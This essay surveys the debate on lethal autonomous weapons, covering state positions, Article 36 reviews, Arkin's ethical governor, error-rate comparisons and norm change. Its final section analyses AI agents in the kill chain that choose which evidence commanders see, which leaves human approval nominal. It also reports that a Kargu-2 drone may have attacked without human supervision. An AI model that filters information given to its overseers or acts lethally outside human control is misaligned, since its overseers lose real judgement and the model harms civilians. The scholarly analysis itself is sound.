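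Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. According to Basumallik and colleagues, successive defence laws require the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver. In June Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy might manipulate such weapons into killing civilians or American troops. By July the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill contained a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. If Congress passed it, US policy on human judgement would be set by statute, and a later defence secretary could not simply rewrite it.

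### How the other objectors differ

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September that the two countries' resistance had put agreement in doubt. Their reasons differ. Russia has been willing to use the word "control". In its papers for the Geneva talks, it has accepted that people should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off, but it insists that each state choose its own form of control. Under this approach, a state could have an operator control the weapon directly, or it could instead make the weapon more reliable or restrict its targets, operating time or area.

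Several of those methods also appear in the ICRC's proposal, but under Russia's approach nobody outside the Russian government could object that it had chosen too few. Although Russia accepts the word and the United States rejects it, Russia gives outsiders much less to examine than the United States, which publishes a fairly detailed account of how its officials decide.

Israel's position is close to the American one. It argues that human judgement will always be part of the process and that IHL already sets the relevant standard. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, has argued that a general ban would be premature while states cannot agree on how to define the weapons it would cover, though it has accepted in principle that people should stay in control of weapons.

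China fits less easily into this group. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese paper divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. A weapon was unacceptable only if it was lethal, operated without any human control throughout its mission, could not be stopped once launched, killed indiscriminately and evolved by itself beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a Harpy that could be stopped after launch would probably be acceptable. China can therefore favour a new legal instrument in principle without giving up anything it is likely to build.

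These differences showed in December 2023, when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons. Russia voted against it, China, Israel and Türkiye abstained, and the United States voted in favour.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Existing law can be enough only if someone applies it before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The treaty prescribes no procedure, but a 2006 ICRC guide describes how reviewers generally work.

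1. They establish whether they are dealing with a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare. A weapon bought from abroad counts as new to the buyer, and a modified weapon can count as well.
2. They collect evidence about what it does. For an autonomous weapon, this means finding out what triggers it, how often it picks the wrong object and whether its performance drops in rain or among buildings.
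3. They check whether a treaty that binds their state bans or restricts this type of weapon, as treaties do with blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.
4. They apply the general prohibitions. The weapon must not by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Reviewers also consider severe damage to the environment. The ICRC would have them consider the Martens Clause too.
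5. They reject the weapon, approve it or approve it with conditions. They might permit an anti-ship weapon on the open sea, for example, but not near a port.

Reviewers judge the weapon by its normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. They cannot determine whether a particular attack will be proportionate, because that depends on who is nearby and on the target's military value at the time. Their approval therefore cannot replace the commander's assessment, but they can tell the commander which assessments the weapon cannot make.

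Legal reviews work best for weapons that stay the same. A rifle works much the same way for years after lawyers examine it, but a drone's recognition software may change every few weeks. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as already familiar from Ukraine that battlefield technology changes faster than armies do. Requiring a full review of every update would make soldiers wait months for a correction that might spare civilians, while exempting all updates would leave them using software that no lawyer has examined. Under the American directive, the need for a new review depends on whether the change is substantial, which is sensible but leaves much to the judgment of whoever decides.

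A larger weakness is that most governments do not seem to carry out reviews at all. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, yet published counts of those known to have a regular review procedure have tended to stay around twenty. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties, so Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule. But the United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, which suggests that a government can take reviews seriously without a treaty.

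Outsiders can seldom check the results of weapons reviews. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish them, and reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. The United States is unusually open about its review procedure but not about individual cases. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss any particular system when reporters asked that year which weapons had been through the directive's senior review. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of a weapon's errors would help an enemy to deceive it. But it also keeps other states from learning what the United States considers "appropriate".

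### From human control to human command

Some writers would replace the term "human control" with "human command". Armies have long distinguished command, which is the authority to give orders and the responsibility for what follows, from control, which is monitoring and adjusting what happens. A general who commands ten thousand soldiers is still considered in charge, despite controlling almost nothing that any of them does in a given minute.

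The Australian researcher Kate Devitt developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) to deal with attacks too fast for a person to follow and missions so slow that nobody could stay attentive throughout. She modelled it on the advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before the mission, a commander would write an "advance control directive" setting out what the weapon may do and under what conditions, and would take responsibility for it.

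The proposal suits the existing-law position because it places human judgement before launch and makes a specific person answerable for it. The US House of Representatives' draft of the 2027 defence bill takes a similar approach. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would require the Pentagon to preserve "human command responsibility" and to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. This is more definite than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since an investigator could at least ask who those people were.

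However, the comparison with a general leaves out what the soldiers contribute. A general can give a broad order because the people carrying it out will notice a white flag or a school bus, and because a court can punish them if they ignore it. Soldiers must also refuse a plainly criminal order. A machine responds to such situations only if someone has foreseen them and programmed a response. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill in a way that an advance care directive did not anticipate. Commanding a machine therefore takes more foresight than commanding soldiers, and the longer the mission, the more foresight it takes. Supporters of this kind of command would need limits on area and duration much like the ICRC's.

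### What the law leaves open

Almost every government agrees that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Whether that law is enough depends on whether governments applying it honestly would reach similar answers, but they might not on some important points.

The Protocol's drafters never had to settle when an attack with a loitering weapon begins, so two armies could cite it in support of different practices. Suppose both plan to release such a weapon for six hours over a district with light traffic. The first army's lawyers believe the attack begins at launch, so its commander has to answer for every possible strike in advance and shortens the mission to forty minutes. The second army's lawyers believe it begins when the weapon selects a truck. They count the software's own checks as precautions and allow the full six hours.

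American policy has a similar gap. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who will determine it. The 2023 revision names the officials who approve a weapon, which partly answers the second objection, but it does not specify how much judgement is enough.

Defenders of existing law reply that lawyers could clarify what "human judgement" means through practice, as they have with "excessive" harm. A treaty written in 2026 would set rules suited to that year's weapons, and under the consensus rule one government could block any later correction. States can meanwhile agree on non-binding standards, as they did with the guiding principles of 2019. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of governments endorsed. The definitions may also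 need only tightening, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for those in the directive.

This is a good reply to the complaint about vagueness, but it relies on lawyers being able to see what armies do. They could debate what counts as "excessive" harm because they could examine bombed buildings, published manuals and some court judgments. With autonomous weapons, much of the relevant practice consists of software settings and confidential reviews. If the main military powers published their review standards and even a few redacted decisions, the claim that existing law can develop by itself would be far more convincing. The Lieber Institute's article is sympathetic to American flexibility but concludes that it needs firmer safeguards, such as minimum review protocols and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. It predicts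 that without them, human judgement will become a formality in a long war.

Better interpretation of existing law would still not settle whether armies should use autonomous weapons against people at all. The law appears to allow it if the attacker can comply with the rules, and the ICRC wants to change that. A government can consistently reply that only the effects of an attack matter, but this makes it harder to explain why the United States insists on human judgement. If a machine produced lawful effects more reliably than a person, an argument based only on effects would give no reason to keep the person involved.

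## The case that autonomous weapons could be more humane

Some roboticists, lawyers and philosophers accept that conclusion. They judge a weapon by the harm it does, so a human decision-maker matters to them only as a way of preventing wrongful deaths. In the same way, few patients would insist that a pharmacist count their pills if a machine miscounted less often. Israel took a similar position in its contribution to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), writing that human control is "not an end in and of itself".

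The argument depends on evidence, because the same reasoning would count against autonomous weapons if they killed more civilians than soldiers do. The answer could differ between a weapon that hunts submarines and one that patrols a street.

### Arkin's argument

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects machines to behave better than soldiers in battle, though not perfectly, and he thinks soldiers have set a low standard.

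Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants. He concludes that ordinary people cannot reliably obey the laws of war in such conditions, even with training.

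A machine doesn't have to share these failings. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint. The driver may be a suicide bomber, or a father taking a sick child to hospital. A soldier who waits to find out may die, but a robot can wait, because if the car explodes the army loses only equipment. A robot also does not panic or want revenge for a friend's death.

Arkin adds that people under stress tend to bend new information to fit what they already expect. He thinks this contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, although their instruments showed the plane climbing. Software could assess each new reading without that expectation. It could also combine data from many more sensors than a person can follow, and robots working alongside soldiers could record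 and report any crimes they detected.

Some of these advantages do not require autonomy. The operator of a remotely controlled robot is just as safe as the programmer of an autonomous one, and can wait just as long at the checkpoint. Better sensors can inform a human decision too. Arkin can reply that people can judge badly even when they are safe. In August 2021 American analysts watched a man in Kabul for hours from a safe distance, mistook him for a bomber and approved a drone strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

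Emotions also restrain people. Arkin cites a claim that only 15 percent of American soldiers in one Second World War study had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned the number, but some soldiers do hesitate to kill, and some refuse criminal orders. A machine would carry out a massacre if a commander ordered one, unless its designers had enabled it to refuse. Arkin acknowledges that armies may not want robots that can refuse orders.

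The Iraq survey is also weaker evidence than it looks. It recorded soldiers' attitudes and the mistreatment they admitted to, but not how often they attacked the wrong person. It gives good reason to want something better than an angry, exhausted soldier, but it doesn't provide an error rate to compare with a machine's.

### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to show how to prevent a robot from carrying out an unlawful attack. With funding from the US Army, they designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

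1. The governor turns sensor data and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Each identification comes with a certainty score, which has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Others come from the rules for that mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
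3. It checks whether the mission's orders require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, the robot holds fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
4. It tries different weapons and release points, estimates the damage from each, and looks for the least harmful combination that would still destroy the target. It then consults a table that sets the acceptable civilian harm for each level of military importance. For the least important targets, the table allows none.
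5. If an option passes every test, the robot may fire. Otherwise the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, so that an operator or the planning software can try something else.

The team ran a prototype in simulation. In one scenario a drone found enemy troops at a funeral. They were inside the permitted zone, but the cemetery counted as cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor allowed the strike after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would damage neither building but might kill people in the taxi.

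The designers assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, which is the hardest part of the problem. Their simulation showed that software can apply rules to facts it already has. The taxi example also shows that the human judgement was made in advance, by whoever filled in the table. That person decided how many bystanders a convoy was worth without knowing that there would be a taxi or who would be in it.

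The prototype is now outdated, since it relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand, whereas engineers now build recognition systems mostly by training them on data. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a later essay, concedes that parts of the architecture are dated but defends Arkin's main point, that a machine only has to do better than the average soldier.

Arkin has been more cautious than many of his supporters. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he called the work "baby-steps" and wrote that success would come neither soon nor easily. He expected such machines to work only in narrow, well-understood situations, in wars between states rather than against insurgents, and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards. But if they proved better than soldiers, he thought armies might have a moral duty to use them. He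 compared this to Human Rights Watch's position that armies attacking targets in cities should use precision-guided weapons.

### The cost of a ban

Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, used this reasoning to argue against a treaty in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They see human conscience as one, unreliable means of protecting civilians. In their view, whether an attacker consistently behaves well enough matters more morally than whether it comes in a human or machine "package".

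Proponents point out that a ban could also lead to deaths. If a treaty stopped anyone from developing a more precise weapon that would have spared a family, nobody would ever know that the treaty had led to those deaths. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, proponents call it morally wrong not to seek such gains. The 2016 *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* from CNAS, a Washington research institute, adds that it makes little sense to base a ban on the current state of the technology, because technology improves.

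Anderson and Waxman do not claim that the gains are certain. They acknowledge that machines may never meet the law's standards in a crowded city, and warn that an unlawful autonomous weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. They prefer to start modestly, with weapons that follow hard rules, such as holding fire or asking an operator whenever they detect a person within a set distance of the target.

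Governments have made similar claims. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, lists five ways autonomy could spare civilians. Weapons could disable themselves after serving their purpose. Software could find civilians in surveillance video, and could estimate a bomb's effects in minutes instead of hours or days. Weapons could strike more accurately by guiding themselves to targets. Robots could scout ahead of a patrol, so soldiers would less often have to shoot back immediately.

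Many of the American examples concern precision. During the Vietnam War, the United States sent hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons can also carry less explosive, and engineers were developing one missile to deliver a ten-pound warhead within a metre of its target. Guided bombs are good evidence that better aim can save lives. But they don't help much in deciding whether a machine should choose the target, because people chose the bridge and aimed the laser.

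Russia told the UN in 2024 that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state, and their moral, religious or ethical beliefs. The last item is odd to include in a humanitarian argument because, while exhaustion causes errors, an operator's moral beliefs may be the only thing that prevents a crime.

### How often people and machines get it wrong

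Even the human error rate is uncertain. In a 2017 investigation for *The New York Times Magazine*, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal examined nearly 150 air strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of those deaths may have been lawful, but in about half of the deadly strikes the journalists could find no Islamic State target nearby. How accurate a machine would have to be to improve on the human record depends on which count is right.

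Some direct comparisons of soldiers and algorithms come from outside combat. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while the algorithms of Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, were correct about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Image recognition has advanced quickly, so these figures are probably out of date. The drop in snow still shows that an accuracy figure means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

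In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that drones in Ukraine able to steer themselves through the final approach succeeded in 70 to 80 percent of their attacks, compared with 10 to 20 percent under manual control. A person typically picks the target first in these attacks. The figures therefore measure how often drones reach the chosen target rather than how well they spare civilians, and a hit on an ambulance would count as a success if the pilot had chosen it.

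The Lieber Institute's 2026 article on the American position cites a reported error rate of 10 percent for Lavender, a decision-support system that generated tens of thousands of human targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. At that rate, 1,000 of every 10,000 people the system marked would be wrongly marked. Lavender did not fire weapons, however. The article also gives no error rate for human analysts doing the same work, so we cannot tell from this figure whether the system was worse than the people it assisted.

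Both sides still make confident claims without such numbers. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, says the autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities, but it reports no measured error rates. In September 2026 a Russian delegate spoke of the "big advantages" of autonomous weapons for humanitarian law, also without giving figures, according to an automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

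### An illustrative calculation

Even a reliable error rate would not settle the matter, because the total harm also depends on how often an army attacks:

wrongful harm = number of attacks × error rate × harm per error

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Case | Attacks | Error rate | Civilian deaths per error | Wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers decide | 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 200 |
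| Machines decide, same number of attacks | 1,000 | 5% | 2 | 100 |
| Machines decide, three times as many attacks | 3,000 | 5% | 2 | 300 |
| The same, with smaller warheads | 3,000 | 5% | 1 | 150 |

Halving the error rate saves 100 lives if nothing else changes. If the army also attacks three times as often, wrongful deaths rise from 200 to 300 despite the lower error rate. Keeping the total at 200 with three times the attacks would require an error rate of about 3.3 percent, a third of the old level. Smaller warheads could achieve the same result by reducing the harm from each error.

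An army might well attack more often, because cheap drones make it worthwhile to strike a single truck that was never worth an expensive missile, and software can find targets faster than analysts can. But the extra attacks might replace shelling that would have killed more people, or end the war sooner. The formula leaves out both possibilities, so a higher total from the new weapons does not prove that the war as a whole became deadlier.

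### Objections and replies

Tests may reveal little about how an autonomous weapon will perform in war, because an enemy will work hard to make the battlefield unlike the test range. Soldiers can paint a tank, cover it with branches or park it beside a school bus. GIGA distinguishes between demilitarised zones, front lines and cities, and a weapon that performs well in an empty buffer zone may fail in a market. A system that keeps learning after deployment also changes from the version that engineers tested.

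Supporters can answer that soldiers also train in exercises and meet surprises. An army could freeze the software after testing, use the weapon only in places like those where it passed, and widen its role as results came in. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic, grants in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, though he thinks something would be wrong with it however accurate the weapon was. The supporters' answer is convincing for a weapon that stays within those limits. It also brings them close to the ICRC, which wants limits on place and target written into law.

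Proportionality raises a different difficulty. A computer may be very good at working out which bomb would kill the fewest bystanders, but Anderson and Waxman accept that programmers have no agreed formula for when the harm is excessive. Training a machine on commanders' past decisions would teach it what they did, including their mistakes.

Anderson and Waxman's hard rules, such as holding fire whenever a civilian might be nearby, avoid the problem because the machine never has to decide how much civilian harm is acceptable. But a weapon that followed this rule would be of little use in a city, and an enemy could protect a tank by parking it among civilians. Commanders would then have a reason to loosen the rule, and someone would have to decide how much harm was acceptable for each exception.

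A single flaw may also affect a whole fleet. Serbia warned the UN in 2024 about the software and hardware faults that come with mass production. Suppose 1,000 weapons each make one attack. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, about ten will do so, and more than thirty is extremely unlikely. If they all share a hidden flaw that has a 1 percent chance of appearing, the average is still ten, but either none or all 1,000 will hit the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British jet as a missile and shot it down, then did the same to an American jet less than two weeks later.

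Proponents reply that engineers can correct a flaw in every copy at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. This works if someone notices the flaw early. People have time to notice it if the fleet attacks in small numbers and waits for the results, but not if it launches everything in an hour. An enemy who discovers the flaw first may also be able to trigger it deliberately.

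The remaining objection is that states may use force more often if it becomes cheaper and safer. Several states told the UN that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for using force. Anderson and Waxman find this argument morally mistaken because withholding a weapon that would protect civilians, in the hope that a bloodier war will deter politicians, treats those civilians as hostages. They add that the amount of war depends far more on politics, diplomacy and the nature of the threat than on weapons, and that force is sometimes needed to stop an atrocity.

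Their reply is persuasive about the decision to go to war, where the effect of any one weapon is hard to isolate. It is less persuasive about the problem in the calculation, which can arise after a war has begun. Anyone who judges weapons by the harm they do has to count the additional attacks as well as the improved accuracy.

### What a fair comparison would have to measure

Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers because both use the same streets, and police and insurers record many of the crashes. A similar study of weapons would have to give people and machines the same mission, in the same kind of place, against an enemy who was trying to deceive them. It would count every wrongful attack, how many people each one harmed, and how many attacks it took to achieve the same military result. It would also count the times people and machines held fire when they should have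 attacked, because a weapon that never fired would make no wrongful attacks. Averages would not be enough, because a fleet of weapons could perform very well until a flaw they all shared appeared.

Independent investigators would have to visit the places that were hit. The Iraq investigation suggests that an army's own count can be too low by a large factor. A machine's log would record only what its sensors detected, so if the software mistook a farmer for a fighter, the log would list him as a fighter.

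The comparison should also show who bears the risk. Suppose a robot patrol changes the deaths in an operation from ten soldiers and two civilians to no soldiers and five civilians. Fewer people die, but more than twice as many civilians do. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons, and their central moral question is whether risk is distributed fairly, not simply how much harm is done in total.

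Finally, the machine should be compared with a well-rested person at a safe distance who has the same sensors and can see the software's advice, not with a frightened soldier with a rifle. If that person and the software together made fewer mistakes than the software alone, the effects-based argument would itself support keeping a human in the decision.

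## The case that technology and practice are changing the values themselves

Some philosophers of technology and scholars of international relations think that people's ideas of acceptable conduct change with the tools they use, and that armed forces are already deciding how much human control is enough when they design, buy and operate weapons. Campaigners for a treaty, defenders of existing law and roboticists like Arkin disagree about which value matters most, but they all treat the value they favour as fixed and ask how to protect it. If values do change with technology and practice, a treaty may come only after soldiers and officials have got used to a lower standard, and its drafters may simply adopt that standard.

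### How a technology can change moral beliefs

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others use the term "technomoral change" for the way technology and morality shape each other. A new technology first changes what people can do. As they get used to it, they expect different things of themselves and each other. In time they may also change their minds about what is right, sometimes without anyone arguing for the change.

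*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) examines "technomoral revolutions", in which technology radically changes the values of a whole society. One example is the contraceptive pill, which became available in the early 1960s.

Before the pill, a woman who had sex with a man had few reliable ways to avoid pregnancy. The risk gave practical support to the rule that sex belonged in marriage. The pill let her separate sex from having children without relying on the man. The number of people using contraception of any kind rose from about 30 million worldwide in the early 1960s to about 900 million in the mid-1990s. Couples came to expect that they could have sex without having a child, and moral opinion changed too. The share of Americans who thought sex before marriage was "not wrong at all" rose from 29 percent in the early 1970s to 55 percent by the 2010s.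 One argument against homosexuality, that sex is legitimate only if it can produce children, also became harder to defend when so many heterosexual couples were trying not to have any.

Hopster and colleagues do not claim the pill did this alone. More women were taking paid work, people were becoming more individualistic, and sexual norms among the young had already loosened in the 1920s. Moral beliefs also helped produce the pill. The American campaigner Margaret Sanger wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy, and in the 1950s her organisation helped pay for the research. The survey figures therefore show that opinion changed after the pill arrived, but not how much of the change the pill caused.

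An army could go through a similar sequence. Once it has loitering munitions, it can attack trucks on a road without sending a pilot over them. Commanders begin to plan on that basis, and soldiers' families expect them to. Ten years later, an officer who wants a pilot to look at each truck before anyone fires may seem reckless with the pilot's life, even though nobody has shown that looking first was a mistake.

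### How routine creates norms

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that norms can come from what organisations do every day as well as from public argument. Scholars of international relations usually look for a norm's origins in public argument, where campaigners take up a cause, diplomats debate it, and enough governments accept it for the rest to feel pressure. But engineers who decide how much an operator's screen will show, and instructors who teach how long to spend looking at it, also help define what counts as doing the job properly.

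Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss distinguish fundamental norms about what is morally right, such as human rights, from procedural norms about what works in a particular organisation, such as acting quickly, obeying orders and keeping one's own troops alive. They think procedures can also shape fundamental norms, whereas scholars have tended to assume that procedures only put those norms into effect. For example, every government might agree that humans must control the use of force, while the operating procedure for each weapon determines what "control" means.

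Bode and Huelss's main example is the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists. Drones suited the military because they were efficient and put no pilots at risk. Lawyers disputed many of the strikes, but in a 2013 poll 75 percent of American voters approved of using drones against people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States. Bode and Huelss conclude that the public, like the armed forces before it, was coming to see drone strikes as appropriate. But a single poll cannot show that drones changed anyone's mind, because those voters might have approved of any method that killed suspected terrorists without American casualties.

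Bode has since developed the argument in several works. One of them, *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (2023), distinguishes practices of saying from practices of doing. A government that publishes a legal justification for a strike makes a claim about what is acceptable, and others can respond to it. A navy that trains its crews to leave a gun on automatic makes no such claim, and few outsiders will know about the training. Yet when many navies do this for decades, it becomes normal, and people easily move from "this is how it's done" to "this is how it should be done".

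The two kinds of practice meet in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where delegates debate future systems although armed forces have used automated ones for decades. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) finds that delegates have ignored the standard set by those older weapons, distanced themselves from it or approved of it, but have not scrutinised it.

### How a smaller human role became acceptable

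Bode's main case in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) is air defence. Bode traces its automation to the 1960s, when navies feared that their crews could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Designers first had machines detect and track objects, and later recognise targets. By the late 1970s, ships carried guns, such as the American Phalanx, that could do all of this automatically. At least 89 states now operate air defence systems of various types.

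No one had to argue that people should have less say over the use of force. The navy wanted its ships to survive, so engineers removed delays, and the slowest part of the system was usually a person. Instructors then taught crews to supervise a process they had once carried out. The designers of the next system took that supervisory role as their starting point and looked for more seconds to save. At each stage, the alternative was a greater risk of losing the ship. Supervision with a few seconds to object became an ordinary form of human control, although mistaken attacks on airliners and friendly aircraft have raised doubts about how well anyone can supervise this way. Bode describes the resulting norm as one that many states built up unintentionally over decades.

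Loitering munitions extend this reduced role to targets on the ground, including people. The anti-personnel models in Bode's sample can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, and the scene may change a lot between launch and attack. Most manufacturers say that a person supervises them, but many models seem able to attack without that person's approval. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. STM replied that an operator carries out the whole of each mission. Whatever happened in Libya, an army that owns a weapon with an autonomous mode will be tempted to use that mode when the enemy jams its radio link.

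The change is harder to see with decision-support systems, because a person still approves every strike and officials can truthfully report that a human decided. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode warns that this can be falsely reassuring, since the person "in the loop" may not understand the situation well enough at the time. She adds that engineers' design choices often determine whether that person can understand and question the software's output, and that users can change only so much afterwards.

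This history clearly shows that the human role has shrunk, but it is weaker evidence that armed forces now think a small role is enough in general. A naval officer may accept having three seconds to veto an attack on an incoming missile and still be appalled by the same arrangement when the target is a man on a motorcycle. The ICRC makes much the same distinction in its treaty proposal. Bode's strongest evidence is therefore that some delegates in Geneva have held up existing air defences as a model of good human control, using a long-standing practice to argue about other weapons.

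Some military habits also favour human control. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that armed forces are organised around control and that many officers do not want to give it up. The US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them, and an analyst wrote in 2007 of its "cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Bode and Huelss still expect the advantages of speed to prevail, because once one army has them, its rivals will feel they have to follow.

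### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned with how automation affects the people who remain. A machinist who used to shape metal by hand, and now watches a machine do it, gradually loses the skill. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Vallor argues that people can lose moral abilities in the same way.

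Her argument draws on Aristotle, who held that people become just or brave by repeatedly acting in those ways. Someone with good moral judgement notices what matters in a situation, weighs it and acts at the right moment. Knowing general principles is not enough for this. A young officer learns when to hold fire by facing such decisions, seeing what follows and having more experienced officers point out mistakes. If machines make most of these decisions, later officers will get less practice. They may still have the authority to overrule the machine but lack the judgement to know when to use it.

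Deskilling could also reinforce itself. As officers got worse at making these decisions, the case for having machines make them would get stronger, and the next generation would practise even less. After thirty years, a comparison between soldiers and software might favour the software partly because relying on it had deprived the soldiers of training. Arkin's argument depends on such comparisons but does not account for this effect.

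Vallor's argument is philosophical, and she does not measure soldiers' moral skills before and after automation. She also accepts that technology can improve these skills. An army could, for example, use simulators to rehearse hard cases far more often than they arise in war. Arkin's evidence about angry troops in Iraq also suggests that soldiers don't reliably learn moral skills from combat. The risk of deskilling is probably greatest in jobs such as planning and analysis, where people have had time to decide carefully and software is now taking over much of the work.

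### When software decides what the human sees

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, applies a related concern to the newest systems, AI agents, in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. An AI agent connects a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to tools and a memory so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. Davidovic is most concerned about agents that combine battlefield data, because officers base their decisions on the resulting picture.

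A commander might ask such an agent, in ordinary language, which trucks in a district are carrying rockets. Four features of agents would then matter.

1. The agent turns the request into smaller goals, such as finding the trucks and ruling out civilian ones, and changes their order as the situation develops.
2. It takes the initiative. If one camera's view is poor, it can send another drone, and it decides when the evidence is good enough to show to a person.
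3. It interprets evidence that conflicts. A video may show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message suggests some other number.
4. It draws on its memory. If a similar pattern came before an ambush last month, it may rate these trucks as more dangerous.

The commander eventually sees three marked trucks and approves an attack. Older software also filtered data, but people had to decide beforehand what it should look for and when it should request human input. Here the agent made those choices. Davidovic concludes that initiative and interpretation have moved from the human to the machine, even though a human approved the attack.

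She proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgement must form a real part of the explanation of why this target was hit and another was not. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who receives a file from a police officer. The officer has included evidence that a person resembling the suspect was nearby and that the suspect owns the right kind of gun, but has left out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor makes the formal decision to charge an innocent person, but the main reason for the mistake is what the officer left out.

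Davidovic considers the reply that designers and testers exercise judgement before anyone uses the agent. She answers that the agent reworks its goals as it runs, so the designer's and commander's intentions may not explain the result. Another reply is that people could monitor the agent as it works. But no one could follow so much processing in real time, so a second AI would have to summarise it. The person reading the summary would be judging whether the agent was working properly, not whether a truck is a lawful target.

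The comparison with the prosecutor is a persuasive argument that a signature means little when the signer has seen only selected evidence. Staff officers have always selected evidence for commanders too, but people were still exercising judgement somewhere in the process. Davidovic goes too far, though, in calling the human presence ineffectual for almost any purpose. If the commander notices that one of the marked trucks is an ambulance and refuses to attack it, that refusal is the main reason it survives. Engineers could also keep the discarded evidence available and make the agent stop and ask by using fixed code that the language model cannot reinterpret. Davidovic herself recommends such fixed elements.

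How far armies have gone in this direction is unclear. Davidovic uses Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the American company Anduril, as her example of what an agent might run, but notes that there is no public evidence that it uses a language model in this role. The American military's AI strategy of January 2026 does call for developing agents for uses ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

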